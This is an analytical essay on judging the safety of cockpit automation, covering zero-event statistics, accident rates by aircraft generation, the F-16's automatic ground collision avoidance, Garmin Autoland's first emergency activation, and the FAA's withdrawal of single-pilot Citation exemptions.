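Accident records cover the outcomes that matter most, but they come late and the numbers are small. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 36 accidents in 2025. In two of them, an airliner responded to a collision-avoidance command during cruise and someone was seriously injured. A planner who counted only collisions would miss these injuries. The list doesn't show whether a pilot or the autopilot flew the manoeuvres, so finding out which was gentler would require the flight data.

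### What a clean record proves

Suppose a dangerous event has the same small probability, p, in every flight hour. The chance of flying n hours without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to

p = 3/n

so after n hours without an event, one can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper addressed to surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication can rule out a risk above about 1 per cent, but not a risk of one in 200.

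The probability targets for aircraft systems are much lower than that. The table shows how long a clean record would have to be to support three of them. Boeing counts 78.3 million flight hours for the world's large commercial jets in 2025. The small fleet is hypothetical, with 50 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Rate to support, per hour | Hours needed without an event | World jet fleet | Fleet of 50 |
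|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Less than 2 days | 2 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | About 5 months | 200 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 38 years | 20,000 years |

Boeing counts 1.97 billion flight hours by large commercial jets since 1959. Even if all those jets had carried the same equipment and it had never failed dangerously, that record would not be enough to support a claim of one dangerous failure per billion flight hours.

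A single event raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so supporting a rate of one in ten million hours would take 47 million hours instead of 30 million. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any event, that the hours are alike and that the equipment stays the same. If the fleet of 50 installed a retrained neural network every six months, each version would fly only 75,000 hours, enough to support a rate of one in 25,000 hours. The manufacturer could count earlier hours only with a good argument that the update had not changed anything relevant.

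*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule becomes too pessimistic when analysts add several bounds together. Suppose a fleet has flown a million hours without any of three kinds of failure. The bound for each kind is three failures per million hours, so adding them gives nine. But the fleet has also had zero failures across the three kinds combined, so the combined bound is still three per million hours.

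A small fleet's bound can be high because its record is short, so a high bound doesn't show that the fleet is dangerous. The operator has to rely on analysis and tests for the rarest events, but it can use its own record to check the assumptions behind that analysis and those tests. For example, if the automation hands control back to the pilot once in 1,000 flights, a fleet making 50,000 flights a year will have about 50 handovers a year, which is enough to find out how pilots respond.

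### Accident rates by generation of aircraft

The best-known evidence that automation has improved safety comes from comparing older jets with newer ones. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts airliners into four generations and gives the ten-year average fatal accident rate for each.

| Generation | Typical equipment | Fatal accidents per million flights |
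|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 (early 1980s) |
| 2, from 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic thrust | 1.11 (late 2000s) |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4, from 1988 | Electronic flight controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 (2025) |

The first two figures date from when those aircraft were leaving service, so the table compares different decades as well as different equipment. Engines, airports and pilot training all improved in the meantime, and Airbus itself gives part of the credit to regulation, training and safety culture.

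Only the last two generations of aircraft can be compared in the same year, and the older one has about three and a half times the fatal accident rate of the newer. But they don't fly for the same airlines or do the same work. Asian Aviation's *IATA* gives 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2025 for members of IATA, the airlines' trade association, and 3.09 for other airlines. If the airlines with the best training and maintenance also tend to buy the newest aircraft, some of the difference between generations is due to the airlines.

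All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft. A regional jet collided with an army helicopter, a 32-year-old cargo 747 veered off a runway and hit a ground vehicle, and a 34-year-old cargo MD-11 lost an engine on take-off. Better flight controls would not have stopped the engine from detaching. Airbus left out the crash of an Air India 787 that killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. The 787 belongs to generation 4, whose fatal accident rate is based on fewer than ten accidents in a decade.

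Rates for particular kinds of accident are more convincing. According to Airbus's *Accident Rates*, the rate of fatal collisions with terrain by aircraft under control was 87 per cent lower for generation 3 aircraft than for generation 2, and the rate of fatal losses of control in flight was 91 per cent lower for generation 4 than for generation 3. Airbus reports a smaller drop, of 60 per cent, in accidents in which aircraft left the runway. Flight controls designed to prevent losses of control would reduce those accidents the most, but a general improvement in airlines or engines would not obviously do so.

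Generation 4 aircraft had no fatal loss of control in the last decade. They made about 21 million flights in 2025 and fewer in earlier years, so they made at most about 210 million over the decade. By the rule of three, that record can't exclude a true rate of one in 70 million flights, which would still be very good.

The difference appears smaller in Boeing's figures for two aircraft that do much the same job. Over their whole service lives, the original A320 family (generation 4) has had 0.07 fatal hull losses per million departures, and the 737 models that preceded the MAX (generation 3) have had 0.08. The comparison is a little unfair to the A320, which entered service about ten years earlier, when flying was more dangerous. Airbus puts the 737 MAX in generation 3, so the two MCAS accidents count against the older generation.

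I think equipment that warns pilots or restrains the aircraft has prevented many accidents of the kinds it was designed for.

 The comparison gives no estimate of what happens when a person leaves the cockpit, because airliners of both generations fly with two pilots.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

Some automation takes over only when the pilot can't act or doesn't realise they need to. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is on course to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up at the last moment.

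AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots between its introduction in 2014 and July 2020. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives a higher total of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. At least one of the pilots was unconscious. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a cockpit video of that incident, the fourth confirmed save. In other cases, the pilot may be awake but disoriented or distracted.

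These saves are stronger evidence than most accident statistics, because the aircraft's predicted path shows what would probably have happened without the intervention. Ground collisions had accounted for about half of F-16 losses and three-quarters of pilot deaths, so the system targeted a large share of the risk.

A nuisance activation is a recovery that the pilot didn't need. It can spoil a low-level manoeuvre, and pilots who experience many may switch the system off. A former pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls that an older system, which only gave warnings, produced nuisance alarms and false commands to pull up. DefenceTalk reports that engineers later adjusted the automatic system's path predictions and altitude margins to make nuisance activations less likely. AFRL gives no count of these activations, so its figures can't show how many occur for each save.

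Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate below about one in 560 recoveries under similar conditions. A rate of one in 560 would be far too high for equipment that an aircraft depends on throughout a flight, but it is excellent for a system that acts only when the pilot would otherwise hit the ground.

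Auto GCAS only has to detect whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It therefore also avoids the problem of detecting pilot incapacitation, which troubled the researchers who studied eMCO. The pilot keeps flying until the system intervenes, so it takes away little practice and few checks.

### The first emergency use of Autoland

Garmin's Autoland takes over for much longer. It chooses an airport, flies there, talks on the radio, lands and stops the engines. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it can start by itself if the pilot stops using the controls for some time or the cabin loses pressure. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* puts the number of equipped aircraft at over 1,700.

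On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the automatic call on the tower's frequency. The call gave the aircraft's position, reported "pilot incapacitation" and said the aircraft would make an emergency automatic landing in 19 minutes on runway 30 right. Early news reports repeated that the pilot was incapacitated.

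The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said this was wrong and both pilots had been able to fly throughout. It said they left the system on because they faced icing, cloud, mountains and a pressure loss they couldn't explain, and that they were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The operator has an interest in defending its crew, but another pilot's account supports part of its statement. He told AIN that he heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency. At least one of the pilots was therefore conscious and talking after the automatic calls began. Ryan reported in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the FAA was investigating.

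The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and kept other traffic away. This was safe whether or not the pilots were conscious. In a different emergency, a controller who believed the call might not ask the pilots what they needed. An STPA analyst would call the controller's mistaken belief a false process model caused by wrong feedback. A call such as "emergency autoland active, pilot condition unknown" would be accurate whether or not the pilots were conscious.

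The operator also described the system as "all-or-nothing". The pilots could let it fly the whole approach or take over completely, but they couldn't leave it only some of the tasks. The system was intended mainly for flights where the pilot had collapsed, but here it gave two healthy pilots another decision to make during an emergency.

One success in one emergency is weak statistical evidence. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, it is compatible with a success rate as low as 5 per cent. Evidence that the system is reliable still has to come mainly from Garmin's tests and the certification work.

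### The Citation exemptions

An approval also depends on people continuing to meet its conditions. Several older models of the Cessna Citation, a small business jet, require two pilots. From 1984 the FAA granted exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly them alone, but it ended the exemptions in September 2026. The change affects roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption For Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

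The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) explains that most of the later exemptions were held by training providers, which trained and tested pilots and then signed their logbooks. In a review that began in 2024, the FAA found incomplete records, required flight training done in a ground training device, and improper tests, some with falsified records. The FAA rescinded or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of the 14 holders in one category because they had broken the conditions or had not answered its questions.

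The arrangement made such problems hard to notice. A training provider was no longer involved once a pilot had the signature, and a pilot might not learn that the provider's exemption had ended. No exemption holder was responsible for how the aircraft were flown.

The FAA's accident comparison is weaker than its evidence of noncompliance. Over 18 years, the exempted Citations flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of other single-pilot Citation models. Because both groups flew with one pilot, the comparison can't show how much a second pilot would have helped. The FAA also divided the accidents by the number of aircraft, not by hours flown. If the exempted jets each flew twice as many hours on average, the two groups' hourly rates would be about the same.

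In October, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the accident record was more than twice that of two-pilot operations, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). That comparison would be more relevant, but it isn't the one in the notice. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that pilots' and operators' groups have asked for the underlying data.

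The notice also cites two fatal accidents, one in San Diego in May 2025 and one in Statesville, North Carolina, that December. The pilot in the first had received an improper test six months earlier, and the second aircraft had no qualified second pilot. Investigators had not determined the cause of either accident, so neither can yet be blamed on flying with one pilot.

When the FAA granted the first exemption, it expected the flights to provide data for future rules. Four decades later, it still lacked a published rate per flight hour. Industry groups object that the decision punishes pilots who followed the rules as well as those who didn't. Bedford has agreed to keep discussing a new route that could involve more training and approved changes to the aircraft. Under any such route, someone would need to record the flight hours and check the training from the start.

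### Choosing the warning signs in advance

Bedford said the exemptions were based on an understanding that providers would train pilots in a certain way, that inspections would take place and that pilots would keep their qualifications current. Someone could have checked each of these assumptions every year, long before there were enough accidents to compare.

A planner can do the same for any transfer by listing what has to remain true for the hazard search, risk calculation and simulator tests to be valid, then choosing an observation that would cast doubt on each assumption. Airlines can't watch for a broken assumption if the manufacturer never told them about it. SKYbrary lists a related EASA proposal to pass certification assumptions about pilots' abilities on to the people who train pilots and run flights.

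| Assumption | Warning sign | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The automation rarely hands back control | More handovers than predicted | Flight data |
| Pilots respond to a failure in time | Slow responses to less serious faults | Flight data and crew reports |
| Crews let a correct collision-avoidance manoeuvre continue | Frequent overrides, especially of one type of command | Flight data |
| A lone pilot wakes a colleague when necessary | Pilots describe waiting because they didn't want to disturb anyone | Confidential reports |
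| Pilots can still fly without the automation | Little manual flying, or poor results in simulator checks | Flight data and training records |
| Pilots receive the approved training | Missing records or the wrong training equipment | Inspections |

The planner should also decide beforehand how many events will trigger a review. Suppose the analysis predicted one automation failure per 100,000 flights and the fleet makes 200,000 flights a year. The fleet should average two failures a year, but chance alone will produce more in some years. If four failures in a year trigger a review and the prediction is correct, there will be a false alarm in about one year in seven. If the true rate is three times the prediction, a review will be triggered in about 85 per cent of years. Raising the threshold to six reduces false alarms to about one year in 60, but the tripled rate will go unnoticed in nearly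 half of years.

The lower threshold is probably better if the response is a review that takes an engineer a few days. If the response is to ground the fleet, the planner might choose the higher one, or use four failures to start an investigation and six to restrict flights. Agreeing on the thresholds and responses in advance makes it harder for a manufacturer or airline to explain away each failure as it happens.

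Monitoring can also change the behaviour it measures. If managers question every pilot who disconnects the automation, pilots may leave it on when they should take over, and disconnections will fall while flights become less safe. Airlines can reduce this risk by keeping the data confidential and asking a sample of crews why they intervened. They should also look at flights on which nobody intervened, because the crew may have missed a failure.
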